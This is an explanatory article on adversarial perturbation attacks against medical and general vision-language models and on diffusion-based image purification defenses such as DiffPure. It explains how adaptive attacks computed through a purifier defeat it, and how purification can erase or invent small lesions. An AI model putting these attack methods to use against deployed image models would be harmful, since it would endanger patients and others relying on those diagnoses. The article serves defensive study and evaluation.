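# Image purification defenses in medicine, satellite analysis and legal evidence: what they protect and what they change

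## Why an image may be altered before a model reads it

Image purification is a defense for AI models that read images. Before the model reads an image, a program rewrites it, usually by removing noise or generating a close copy, to try to destroy any changes an attacker has hidden in it. The program may also remove a real detail or add a false one, and in medicine, satellite analysis and legal evidence, a small detail can determine the conclusion.

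The path of a chest X-ray shows where such a program would run. The detector in the X-ray room produces a digital file, which the hospital network carries to an image archive, and radiologists and AI products take their copies from there. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes a version of the last step in which hospitals send images from their local systems to a shared platform. The platform forwards each image to an AI product suited to the disease, body part and type of scan, and the product sends back its interpretation. Chest images are a common case. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* evaluates an NHS England programme, launched in 2023, that funded 66 hospital trusts to adopt such tools.

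An attacker could change an X-ray on the workstation next to the scanner, on the network, in the archive or on the forwarding platform. Somebody who submits their own images, such as an insurance claimant, can alter them without breaking into any system. Input sanitization means altering an input to remove an attack before a model reads it. A sanitizer would normally sit directly in front of the model, so that it can act on changes made at any earlier point. It doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the machine that runs the model.

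### Changes of a few grey levels

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a model give a wrong answer while people notice little or nothing. Researchers usually define "small" by a limit called epsilon. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, write it in the standard form:

$$x' = x + \delta, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

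Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change and $x'$ the attacked image. The second part means that no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software often rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A limit of 2/255 therefore allows two grey levels: a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. The attacker may do this to every pixel at once. (Some papers scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead, and then 2/255 is only one grey level.)

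Random changes of this size have almost no effect. Banerjee and Saifuddin tested random and optimized changes on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, using everyday photographs and a limit of four grey levels. On questions about objects, the model scored 85.7% with the original photographs, 85.8% with random noise and 70.0% with an optimized perturbation. A model combines evidence from tens of thousands of pixels, so random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that their effects add up.

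How large epsilon can get before people notice depends on the image. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a computed similarity score instead of human viewers. At an epsilon of 0.01, all three of its medical datasets passed. At 0.03 the kidney tissue images failed, and at 0.05 all three datasets failed. These thresholds are rough because the score only approximates what a radiologist would notice.

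Epsilon also doesn't cover every attack. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes manipulated X-rays that a generative model produces without editing pixels directly and that remain plausible as radiographs. A defense tested only at 2/255 may or may not stop them.

### What attacks do to medical models

Researchers measure a model's accuracy both with and without an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it classifies correctly, for a stated attack. For models that answer questions, researchers count correct answers instead.

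Banerjee and Saifuddin measured both on 16,873 chest X-ray images with 34,863 multiple-choice questions, again at four grey levels. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 74.1% for the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model (which takes an image and text and replies in text). It fell from 76.4% to 17.4% for Gemma 4, a related general-purpose model. In one example, MedGemma correctly places a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, but after the attack it places the area at the base of the right lung. It still identifies the catheter in an attacked X-ray, so a user who checked that answer would have no reason to doubt the one about the lung.

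In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) got a more drastic result with LLaVA-Med, another medical vision-language model. Under an attack limited to changes of four grey levels, 1% of its answers on a pooled set of 99 test items were still correct. It reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. Random changes of the same size were also harmless. This is a small test of one model, but the attack needed neither the question nor access to the part of the model that writes the answer.

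An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested 18 images of confirmed cancers. Perturbations made with full access to MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time. Perturbations made on other models and then transferred succeeded 37% of the time against MedGemma, 44% against GPT-5, 17% against Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The last three models have since been replaced by newer ones. Banerjee and Saifuddin found only a modest drop for the same model family as MedGemma, but their perturbation did not depend on the question, and the two studies used different images and counted success differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so a robustness figure is hard to trust without a description of the attack.

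Narrower medical classifiers are no safer. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites results in which classifiers correctly labelled only 6.4% of MRI scans, 23.9% of mammograms and 25.6% of CT images after changes limited to 0.004, or about one grey level, per pixel. An attacker also doesn't always have to compute a new change for each image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed, faint pattern to microscope images, with a looser limit of 20 levels. On one dataset, the pattern cut the accuracy of KimiaNet, a pathology model that was not used to design it, from 92.8% to 46.9%.

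### How often this happens outside research

Confirmed cases of adversarial attacks are hard to find. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research center, wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research, and the public record since then gives little reason to revise that. Talks at the 2026 European radiology congress are typical. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends reports that the real incident the speakers described was the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Irish health service's computers, while the manipulated scans shown came from a research demonstration.

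One plausible motive for altering a medical image is fraud. In *Medusa* (2025), Shang, Liu and colleagues mention people who fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim compensation or insurance money. Matthew Lungren, a Stanford radiology researcher, had already said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there are many easier ways to defraud the system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that most published attacks rely on mathematics that practical attackers may not use.

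The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a successful perturbation leaves a normal-looking image and a wrong answer that resembles an ordinary model error. A hospital could be attacked without ever finding out. The vulnerability is well established, but almost nothing is known about how often anyone exploits it, so it is hard to say how much damage from a defense is acceptable.

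### Ways of cleaning an image

The simplest sanitizers are standard image operations:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and part of the perturbation goes with it.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds pixels to fewer grey levels.
- Resizing resamples the image to different dimensions, often by a random amount, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with what the attacker planned.
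- Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighborhood.

Bit-depth reduction illustrates the weakness of this group. Suppose a sanitizer rounds 256 grey levels down to 32, in steps of eight. If an attacker brightens every pixel by two levels, about three quarters of the pixels stay within their step and the change disappears. The other quarter cross into the next step, and their change grows from two levels to eight. A faint shadow in the lung that differs from its surroundings by five levels may also lose its edge or vanish, because rounding affects it in the same way as the perturbation.

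A purifier is a sanitizer that denoises or regenerates the image, usually with a generative model trained on clean images. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code, losing any detail the code can't hold. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to detect generated ones. A GAN purifier searches for the image closest to the input that the GAN can produce, and passes that on. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a model trained on clean images.

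All three rely on a prior, which is what a generative model has learned about how images usually look. The model uses it to fill in details that can't be determined from the data. This makes them better than blurring or rounding at preserving detail, because a prior can restore a sharp rib edge that a blur would smear. It also means that part of the output is based on other people's X-rays.

Published results on sanitized medical images are mixed. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six vision-language models with 1,000 medical images and used an AI judge to grade the damage from 0 to 1. Defenses such as added noise or ComDefend (a pair of networks that compress and rebuild the image) lowered the grade from 0.75 to about 0.51 for one model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for another, reductions of roughly a third and a half. Shang and colleagues report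 success rates above 90% against systems that write reports on X-rays or diagnose from them, and say their attack still worked against bit-depth reduction, random resizing, ComDefend and the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

The result of any such test depends on whether the attacker took the sanitizer into account. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, purifier included, so that the altered image still fools the model after cleaning. Loughzali and colleagues studied tokenizers, which compress images into codes for other models, rather than security purifiers. But in one of their set-ups a tokenizer encodes a medical image and decodes it again before a classifier reads it, which is how an autoencoder sanitizer works. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a diseased image above a healthy one (0.5 is guessing). An attack on the tokenizer alone left the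 AUC at 0.85 or higher. An attack computed through the encoder, decoder and classifier together pushed it to 0.013 or lower, with changes limited to one grey level. None of the six defenses they tried, which were based on noise or retraining, fixed every failure, and several failed once the attack targeted the defense itself. So rebuilding an image does not by itself protect against an attacker who knows it will happen.

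### Defenses that leave the image alone

In adversarial training, developers change the model by adding attacked images to its training data, with the correct answers or representations, until it learns to resist them. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Banerjee and Saifuddin's figures for LLaVA-1.5 and three retrained versions indicate how much the loss varies, in a test on everyday photographs with attacks limited to four grey levels.

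| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 63.1% | 42.8% |
| SLADE | 63.1% | 53.9% |
| FARE | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| TeCoA | 52.1% | 50.7% |

TeCoA loses little accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unattacked images is 11 points lower, and most real images are unattacked. SLADE does better on both counts here, but its robust accuracy drops to 50.9% when the limit is on the attacker's total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. A hospital that buys a finished product also usually can't retrain it, so much of a sanitizer's appeal is that it needs no access to the model.

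Detection uses a separate program to estimate whether someone has tampered with an image and to raise an alarm if so. It leaves the image and the model unchanged, but the hospital still has no trustworthy answer from the model, and someone has to deal with the false alarms. The detector can also select which images go to a purifier, which is called gating.

### What cleaning can add or remove

A purifier can remove a real detail that the original image recorded, which is called erasure. For example, it might smooth a nodule a few millimeters wide in the chest X-ray into the surrounding lung. It can also add a realistic detail that was not in the scene, such as a convincing nodule where blood vessels happen to cross. This is called hallucination. Both terms refer here to changes in the image. LLaVA-Med's invented eye disease was an error in the model's answer, since the retina in the image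 still looked healthy.

Many changes are harmless. A purifier can alter every pixel of the dark background around the patient without affecting the diagnosis. The processed image needs to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with the scene on the details that matter for the decision, so the same change can be harmless for one purpose and damaging for another. For example, smoothing the texture of the lungs hardly affects a model that checks the position of a breathing tube, but it could make the image useless for a model that looks for early scarring. Changes that a person would ignore may also affect a model's output, which is why benchmarks such as *MedFM-Robust* (2026) test medical models on 40 kinds of image alteration.

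When attacks are rare, a purifier can do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 X-rays a year through a purifier, attackers have altered ten of them, and the purifier erases a finding in one image out of every thousand. In this invented example, the purifier prevents at most ten wrong answers but hides findings in about a hundred images. With a thousand attacks, or an erasure rate of one in a million, it could do more good than harm.

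The radiologist may never see the purified image, because the purifier usually processes only the copy sent to the model, while the radiologist opens the original from the archive. If the purifier adds a false nodule, the model flags it, and the radiologist checks the original, finds nothing and dismisses the flag as a false alarm. An erased nodule is harder to catch, because the model reports a clear chest and the radiologist has no indication that it read a different image. A careful radiologist may still find the nodule in the original, but if the hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays to read first, this one can wait at the bottom of the list. Moving the purifier in front of the archive would give the radiologist and the model the same image, but nobody could check what the purifier had changed unless the hospital also kept the untouched file.

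## How diffusion purification works and why it loses small details

The amount of noise a diffusion purifier adds to an image determines both how well it removes an attack and how much of a small finding remains. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind.

### From noisy image to clean-looking image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding known amounts of noise to clean images and having a neural network estimate the noise. From that estimate they can compute the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more typical of the training images. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) shows that the gradual addition of noise has an exact mathematical reverse, and that the score is the only unknown in its equation. A program can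 therefore create a new image that resembles the training set by starting from pure noise and following the reverse process.

DiffPure starts from a noisy version of the input instead. Time runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and the purification strength $t^*$ is the time at which the purifier stops adding noise. It can jump there in one step:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

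Here $x_a$ is the incoming image, attacked or not, and $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number $\alpha$ depends on $t^*$ through the noise schedule $\beta$, the rate at which noise comes in:

$$\alpha = e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds}, \qquad \beta(t) = 0.1 + 19.9\,t$$

With this usual schedule, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20 and the integral is $0.1t^* + 9.95t^{*2}$. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) divides the same schedule into 1,000 steps, so its step 100 is $t^* = 0.1$. At that point the integral is 0.1095 and $\alpha$ is 0.896. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this is about 41 of the 256 grey levels, which looks like heavy film grain.

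The purifier then runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so a $t^*$ of 0.1 takes 100 steps. In each step, the purifier moves the image slightly in the direction of the score and adds a little new noise. The purified image goes to the classifier. The purifier doesn't have to be designed for a particular attack.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A standard attack that changed each pixel by up to eight grey levels reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to 0%. With DiffPure at $t^* = 0.1$, accuracy was 89.0% on clean images and 70.6% under an adaptive attack. Later tests with stronger attacks gave much lower accuracy under attack.

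### What the two theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. In the first, $p_t$ is the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ is the same for attacked images:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It decreases as noise increases, so clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart until there is no difference left. In the proof, the rate of decrease is $\frac{1}{2}\beta(t)$ times the Fisher divergence, which compares the scores of the two distributions and can't be negative.

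The proof only requires both distributions to be smooth and to fall off quickly, so $q$ doesn't have to be a distribution of attacked images. If $p$ is the distribution of chest X-rays without a nodule and $q$ the distribution of X-rays with one, the same theorem applies, and noise makes those two groups harder to tell apart too. A purifier is only useful if the attack disappears before the nodule does, and the theorem doesn't establish which disappears first.

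The second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ can end up from the clean image $x$. In terms of $\alpha$, and with any chosen probability below 100%, the limit is

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} + \frac{C_2}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The double bars stand for the norm, or total size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. $C_1$ depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability, and $C_2$ comes from an assumed limit on the size of the score. The distance is at most the size of the attack plus a term for the random noise and a term for the model's corrections. These last two terms are zero when $t^*$ is zero and grow with it.

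The limit is too loose to protect a small finding. For a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, at $t^* = 0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the noise term alone is about 47. A faint lesion of 3 by 3 pixels, like the one in the example below, has a norm of 0.15, so the purifier could remove it completely and stay far within the limit.

Real outputs can be much closer to the original image than the bound allows, but purification still moves them away from it. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with attacks that changed each pixel by up to eight grey levels. Purification increased the distance between the attacked images and the clean ones from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to a single pixel from 8 grey levels to about 80. Structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look (1 means identical), fell from 0.965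 to 0.796. They found the same pattern in larger photographs and with several types of attack, so an image whose correct label has been restored usually still differs from the original.

### A sweet spot for labels

Nie and colleagues conclude that $t^*$ has to be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve "label semantics", and that a value between these limits gives high robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Against one attack, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. The best values were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

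Accuracy is a natural measure for these datasets because they include labels but no record of which details matter. A purified photograph of a truck counts as a success if the classifier still picks "truck" out of ten options, even if the purifier has changed the number plate. Choosing the noise level that gives the best accuracy therefore protects a detail only to the extent that the label depends on it.

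In their tests on photographs of faces, raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed clean accuracy at recognizing eyeglasses, which went from 93.9% to 93.8%. Clean accuracy at recognizing a smile, which is harder, fell from 89.8% to 87.6%. The purifier and the type of photograph were the same, so the loss of accuracy depended on which feature was being recognized.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to unattacked photographs from the ImageNet collection and then denoised them. With little noise, a leopard stayed a leopard but its eyes changed. Around halfway to pure noise, the class suddenly switched, although some small features remained. One leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colors and black spots. They also compared a classifier's internal activity for 10,000 original and regenerated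 images. The early layers, which respond to small local features, began to change at low noise, well before the layer that determines the class changed sharply.

DiffPure's settings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are well below that halfway point, where purification is fairly unlikely to change an image's class but already alters small features. Those settings are reasonable for a model that identifies animals but riskier for one that looks for nodules, because the class then depends on a small feature.

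The best amount of noise also depends on the attack. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 and found that robust accuracy kept rising until about step 200, or a $t^*$ of 0.2. They also point out that developers can't properly validate such settings, because diffusion models are trained without adversarial examples. A developer preparing for stronger attacks than the published ones will probably choose more noise.

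### What the noise does to a nine-pixel lesion

Medical imaging researchers measure what can still be detected in an image by calculating how well an ideal observer could decide whether a known signal is present (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*). An ideal observer makes the best possible use of the data, so no person or AI model can do better at that task. The same calculation works for the noisy image inside a purifier.

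Suppose a grey image may contain a lesion of 3 by 3 pixels that is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings. On the scale from −1 to 1 this is about six grey levels. The observer knows the lesion's shape, brightness and position and everything else in the image, and only has to decide whether the lesion is there. After the purifier has added its noise, the best method is to subtract the known background and add up the nine pixels. The lesion contributes $\sqrt{\alpha} \times 0.05 \times 9$ to the sum. The noise partly cancels between pixels, so its standard deviation in the sum is $\sqrt{1-\alpha} \times 3$. The ratio of the two is the detectability:

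$$d' = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\times 0.05\times 3}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

At $t^* = 0.04$, $\alpha$ is 0.980 and $d'$ is 1.06. At $t^* = 0.1$, $d'$ is 0.44. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the observer, given one image with the lesion and one without, picks the one with the lesion. With Gaussian noise, it equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives 77% at the weaker setting and 62% at the stronger one. Before the purifier added noise, the observer would always have been right.

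A lesion of the same contrast that covers 400 pixels (20 by 20) is much easier to detect because the noise averages out over more pixels. The factor 3 in the formula becomes 20, and the AUC at $t^* = 0.1$ is 0.98.

The same arithmetic applies to the attack. On the scale from −1 to 1, a limit of two grey levels is 4/255. If the attacker moves every pixel of a 96-by-96 image by the full amount, the perturbation has a norm of 96 × 4/255, or 1.51. This is ten times the small lesion's 0.15, even though the attack changes each pixel by less than a third as much as the lesion does. Because $d'$ is the norm multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, all three are directly comparable. The table gives the AUC of an ideal observer who knows exactly what to look for.

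| Purification strength $t^*$ | 9-pixel lesion | 400-pixel lesion | Perturbation of two grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Nie and colleagues argue that a small $t^*$ is enough because adversarial perturbations are usually small. They are small at each pixel, but this one is larger in total than either lesion. Noise at $t^* = 0.1$ hides the small lesion as well as noise at $t^* = 0.5$ hides the perturbation, and at every strength the small lesion is hidden more than the large lesion or the perturbation. If DiffPure removes such a perturbation at $t^* = 0.1$, the added noise can't be the main reason.

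The example is idealized, mostly in ways that favor the purifier. A real radiologist or model has to search the whole image and tell a lesion from a blood vessel without knowing what the healthy background would have looked like. Scanner noise makes this harder, and all of these difficulties would lower the figures.

A few simplifications may make the lesion seem harder to detect than it is in practice. Many diffusion models expect color images, and if the purifier copies a grey image into three color channels and adds separate noise to each, the small lesion's AUC at $t^* = 0.1$ rises to 0.71. Higher resolution has a larger effect, raising the AUC to 0.89 if the image has four times as many pixels per side and the same lesion therefore covers 12 by 12 pixels. However, the attack's norm grows by the same factor, so the purifier may need a higher $t^*$. A finding may also come with other signs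 of disease that are easier to see.

### Why no later step can recover the lesion

DiffPure's reverse process receives the noisy image and nothing else from the patient. Nie and colleagues write the whole procedure as two random draws, one after the other:

$$p(x\,|\,x_a) = \int p\big(x(t^*)\,|\,x_a\big)\;p\big(x\,|\,x(t^*)\big)\;dx(t^*)$$

The first factor is the step that adds noise, and the second is the reverse process. The original input $x_a$ appears only in the first factor. The new random numbers the reverse process adds contain no information about this patient either.

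Under the data processing inequality, processing data can't increase the information they hold about something else. As Li and colleagues note, denoising therefore can't improve an ideal observer's performance. In the example, 0.62 is the limit for every step after the noise is added, including the reverse process, the diagnostic model and a radiologist's reading of the purified image. A larger or better-trained diffusion model doesn't raise it. A guided purifier, which also uses the input during reconstruction, can exceed the limit, but it may let some of the attack back in.

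Li and colleagues also ran experiments, using ordinary denoisers rather than security purifiers. They simulated nuclear medicine scans, half of them with a faint blob, and trained neural networks to remove the noise. In the main tests, every observer detected the blob better in the noisy originals than in the denoised images. For example, one observer's AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.616 when a 15-layer network denoised the images.

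The images still scored far better on the usual measures. With another type of denoiser, the typical pixel error fell from 75 to about 11.5 and structural similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.95. Deeper denoisers scored better on these measures, but the most capable observers did worse on their output. Performance fell most for small blobs and did not fall significantly for the widest ones. A developer who checks a purifier only for pixel error or similarity could pick the version that hides the most small findings.

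In one case, denoising did help a neural network detect the blob, because the network had few layers and couldn't handle the noise well by itself. A diagnostic model might likewise benefit from a purifier if its scans are already noisy. But DiffPure first adds noise of its own, so the fair comparison is between the purified scan and the original.

### What the prior puts in the gap

The reverse process has to produce a complete image, so it fills in whatever the noise has hidden from its prior. Nie and colleagues include a simple case, meant as a check on their computations, in which one can calculate the result exactly. Suppose a pixel's value in clean images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Given the noisy value $x_t$, the average output of a perfect reverse process is

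$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 + \sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}\;x_t}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}$$

This is a weighted mixture of the normal value ($\mu_0$) and what the purifier received ($x_t$). Adding more noise lowers $\alpha$ and puts more weight on the normal value. With $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and $t^* = 0.1$, a pixel that was 0.05 brighter than normal (about six grey levels) ends up, on average, only 0.004 brighter (about half a level).

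The principle explains how DiffPure can remove a perturbation that the noise hasn't hidden, although the pixels in real images aren't independent. Yuezhang and Wei purified pairs of slightly different CIFAR-10 inputs, using the same random numbers for both, and measured how much of the difference remained. At $t^* = 0.1$, about 23% was left after the complete process. Adding the noise reduces the difference by only about a tenth, so the learned reverse process accounts for most of the reduction. According to their analysis, the reverse process shrinks differences that make an image unlike the training images and largely preserves differences between plausible images.

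Purification may keep a lesion or remove it, depending on the model's training data. A model trained on many similar lesions may treat one as normal variation, but a model trained on healthy scans, or on photographs of animals and cars, has not learned to distinguish it from a perturbation.

Even a perfect prior can't reliably preserve the nine-pixel lesion, though. Suppose that one training image in a hundred has exactly this lesion in this place, and that the reverse process samples from the possible clean images in proportion to their probability given the noisy image. At $t^* = 0.1$ the noisy image provides so little evidence that the odds hardly change. The lesion reappears in about 1.2% of the images that had it, and a new one appears in 1.0% of those that didn't. Even the 400-pixel lesion reappears only 47% of the time, because the evidence for it, though strong, has to overcome prior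 odds of 99 to 1. If half the training images have the small lesion, it reappears in 52% of the images that had it and appears in 48% of those that didn't.

These numbers are invented, and real models only approximate such a draw, but the example illustrates that erasure and hallucination have the same cause. When a recorded detail is too faint to affect the result, the purifier replaces it with a plausible one. Both kinds of output look realistic, so viewers cannot tell from appearance which details are real.

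Details can also differ between runs. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did. When Nie and colleagues switched off the randomness in the reverse process, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Other researchers use the same procedure because they want the prior to supply missing detail. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to a crude painting made of colored strokes and denoises it into a realistic image, for instance of a bedroom. The texture of the bedding and the shadows come from the prior. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting, and noise settings between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. DiffPure's tests on faces used 0.4 and 0.5, which are within the range that *SDEdit* used to turn crude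 paintings into realistic images.

In medicine, the methods most similar to diffusion purification are anomaly detectors, which deliberately remove signs of disease from images. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) describes one for microscope images of cells, with a model trained only on cells from slides without disease. The program adds noise to a cell image up to a chosen $t^*$, denoises it into a "pseudo-normal" version and measures the difference from the original. A large difference suggests an abnormal cell. *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2023) describes a similar system for brain scans, in which the model uses the tissue around a noisy patch to estimate the healthy anatomy inside it.

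These systems are not security purifiers, and they are an extreme case because they train only on healthy images. A hospital's purifier should train on clean images, meaning unattacked ones, including those that show disease. If its developers take "clean" to mean "normal", they will have built something close to an anomaly detector, but without the part that reports the anomaly.

Anomaly detectors face a related problem because they must remove lesions while preserving the rest of the image. *CADD* (2025), a method for brain images, warns that noise strong enough to remove a lesion can also erase features that distinguish one healthy brain from another. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), which looks for brain injury in newborns, uses intermediate noise levels because they suppress the lesion only partly and preserve more of the patient's own anatomy. According to the review *Unsupervised Deep Generative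 Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), the accuracy with which such systems locate disease varies greatly with its type and shape. So even programs designed to erase lesions don't do it reliably, and a purifier's effect on one kind of finding is a poor guide to its effect on another. Newer purifiers such as *DBLP* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) still aim to improve the trade-off between removing the attack and preserving the image.

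## What newer purifiers protect and what they preserve

Purifiers work best against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to eight grey levels and then passed the attacked images through several purifiers. Without a purifier, the classifier's accuracy was 94.8% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. With DiffPure, it was 88.2% on clean images and 87.3% on attacked ones, so the attack had almost no effect, but purification lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

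Purifiers also cope better than adversarial training with unexpected kinds of attack, which is an advantage for a hospital because it can't choose its attackers' methods. *DBLP* lists a classifier trained against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. It keeps 65.9% accuracy under such attacks, but only 8.3% when the limit applies to the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels strongly. DiffPure's accuracy is 42.2% under the first kind of attack and 44.3% under the second.

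In 2022, DiffPure also seemed to hold up well against attackers who did know about it. Besides the 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier, Nie and colleagues reported 71.2% on clean ImageNet photographs and 44.4% on photographs attacked with changes of up to four grey levels.

### What stricter tests found

To attack a purifier and a classifier together, a program must calculate how changing each pixel would affect the final answer after all the purifier's steps. An exact calculation takes a great deal of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves another equation numerically and is only as accurate as its solver. Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with a version that has fewer steps, calculated the effects directly through that version, and averaged them over the purifier's random noise. Their method reduced DiffPure's accuracy on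 attacked CIFAR-10 images from 74.4% to 46.8%. The purifier was the same, so the higher figure was partly due to a weaker attack.

The result was worse for DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. Its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 0%.

Newer purifiers do better than DiffPure, but their figures are hard to compare because the papers calculated the attack differently. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculated it exactly, while *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used Lee and Kim's approximation. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images, with each paper's own figures for DiffPure.

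| Purifier and source of the figures | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | ImageNet, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure (Dou and colleagues) | 93.1% / 62.1% | 79.5% / 36.9% |
| DiffPure (Dou and colleagues) | 92.5% / 42.2% | 77.5% / 30.2% |
| Frequency-based (Pei, Ma and colleagues) | 92.2% / 59.4% | 71.9% / 59.8% |
| Attention-based (Pei, Lyu and colleagues) | 93.2% / 59.4% | 74.5% / 60.1% |
| DiffPure (both papers by Pei and colleagues) | 90.1% / 56.8% | 72.9% / 48.2% |

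DiffPure scores 48.2% on attacked ImageNet photographs in one set of tests and 30.2% in the other. The two sets used different classifiers, and the attack ran for 20 steps in the tests by Pei and colleagues and 200 in those by Dou and colleagues. The two papers by Pei and colleagues also report the same ImageNet figures for DiffPure despite giving different attack limits, four grey levels in one and eight in the other. A purifier's lead over DiffPure within the same paper is therefore more informative than its absolute score. On ImageNet, that lead is about 7 points for AMRM-Pure and 12 for each of the other two.

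Some published records come from easier tests. *NADD* (2026) reports 44.2% on ImageNet and *DBLP* 74.8%, both under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker against diffusion purifiers than their own attack. On CIFAR-10, AMRM-Pure scores 75.8% under AutoAttack and 62.1% under the stronger attack.

The 36.9% for AMRM-Pure comes from the most demanding ImageNet test among these papers. It means a well-informed attacker still defeats the system on more than six images in ten.

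Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed an attack against one diffusion purifier and tried it on eight others in front of the same classifier. With changes of up to four grey levels, it succeeded on 58% to 96% of images, depending on the purifier. Against DiffPure, it succeeded on 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary attack that ignored purification. However, the attacker had full access to the classifier, which an outsider may not have with a commercial medical product.

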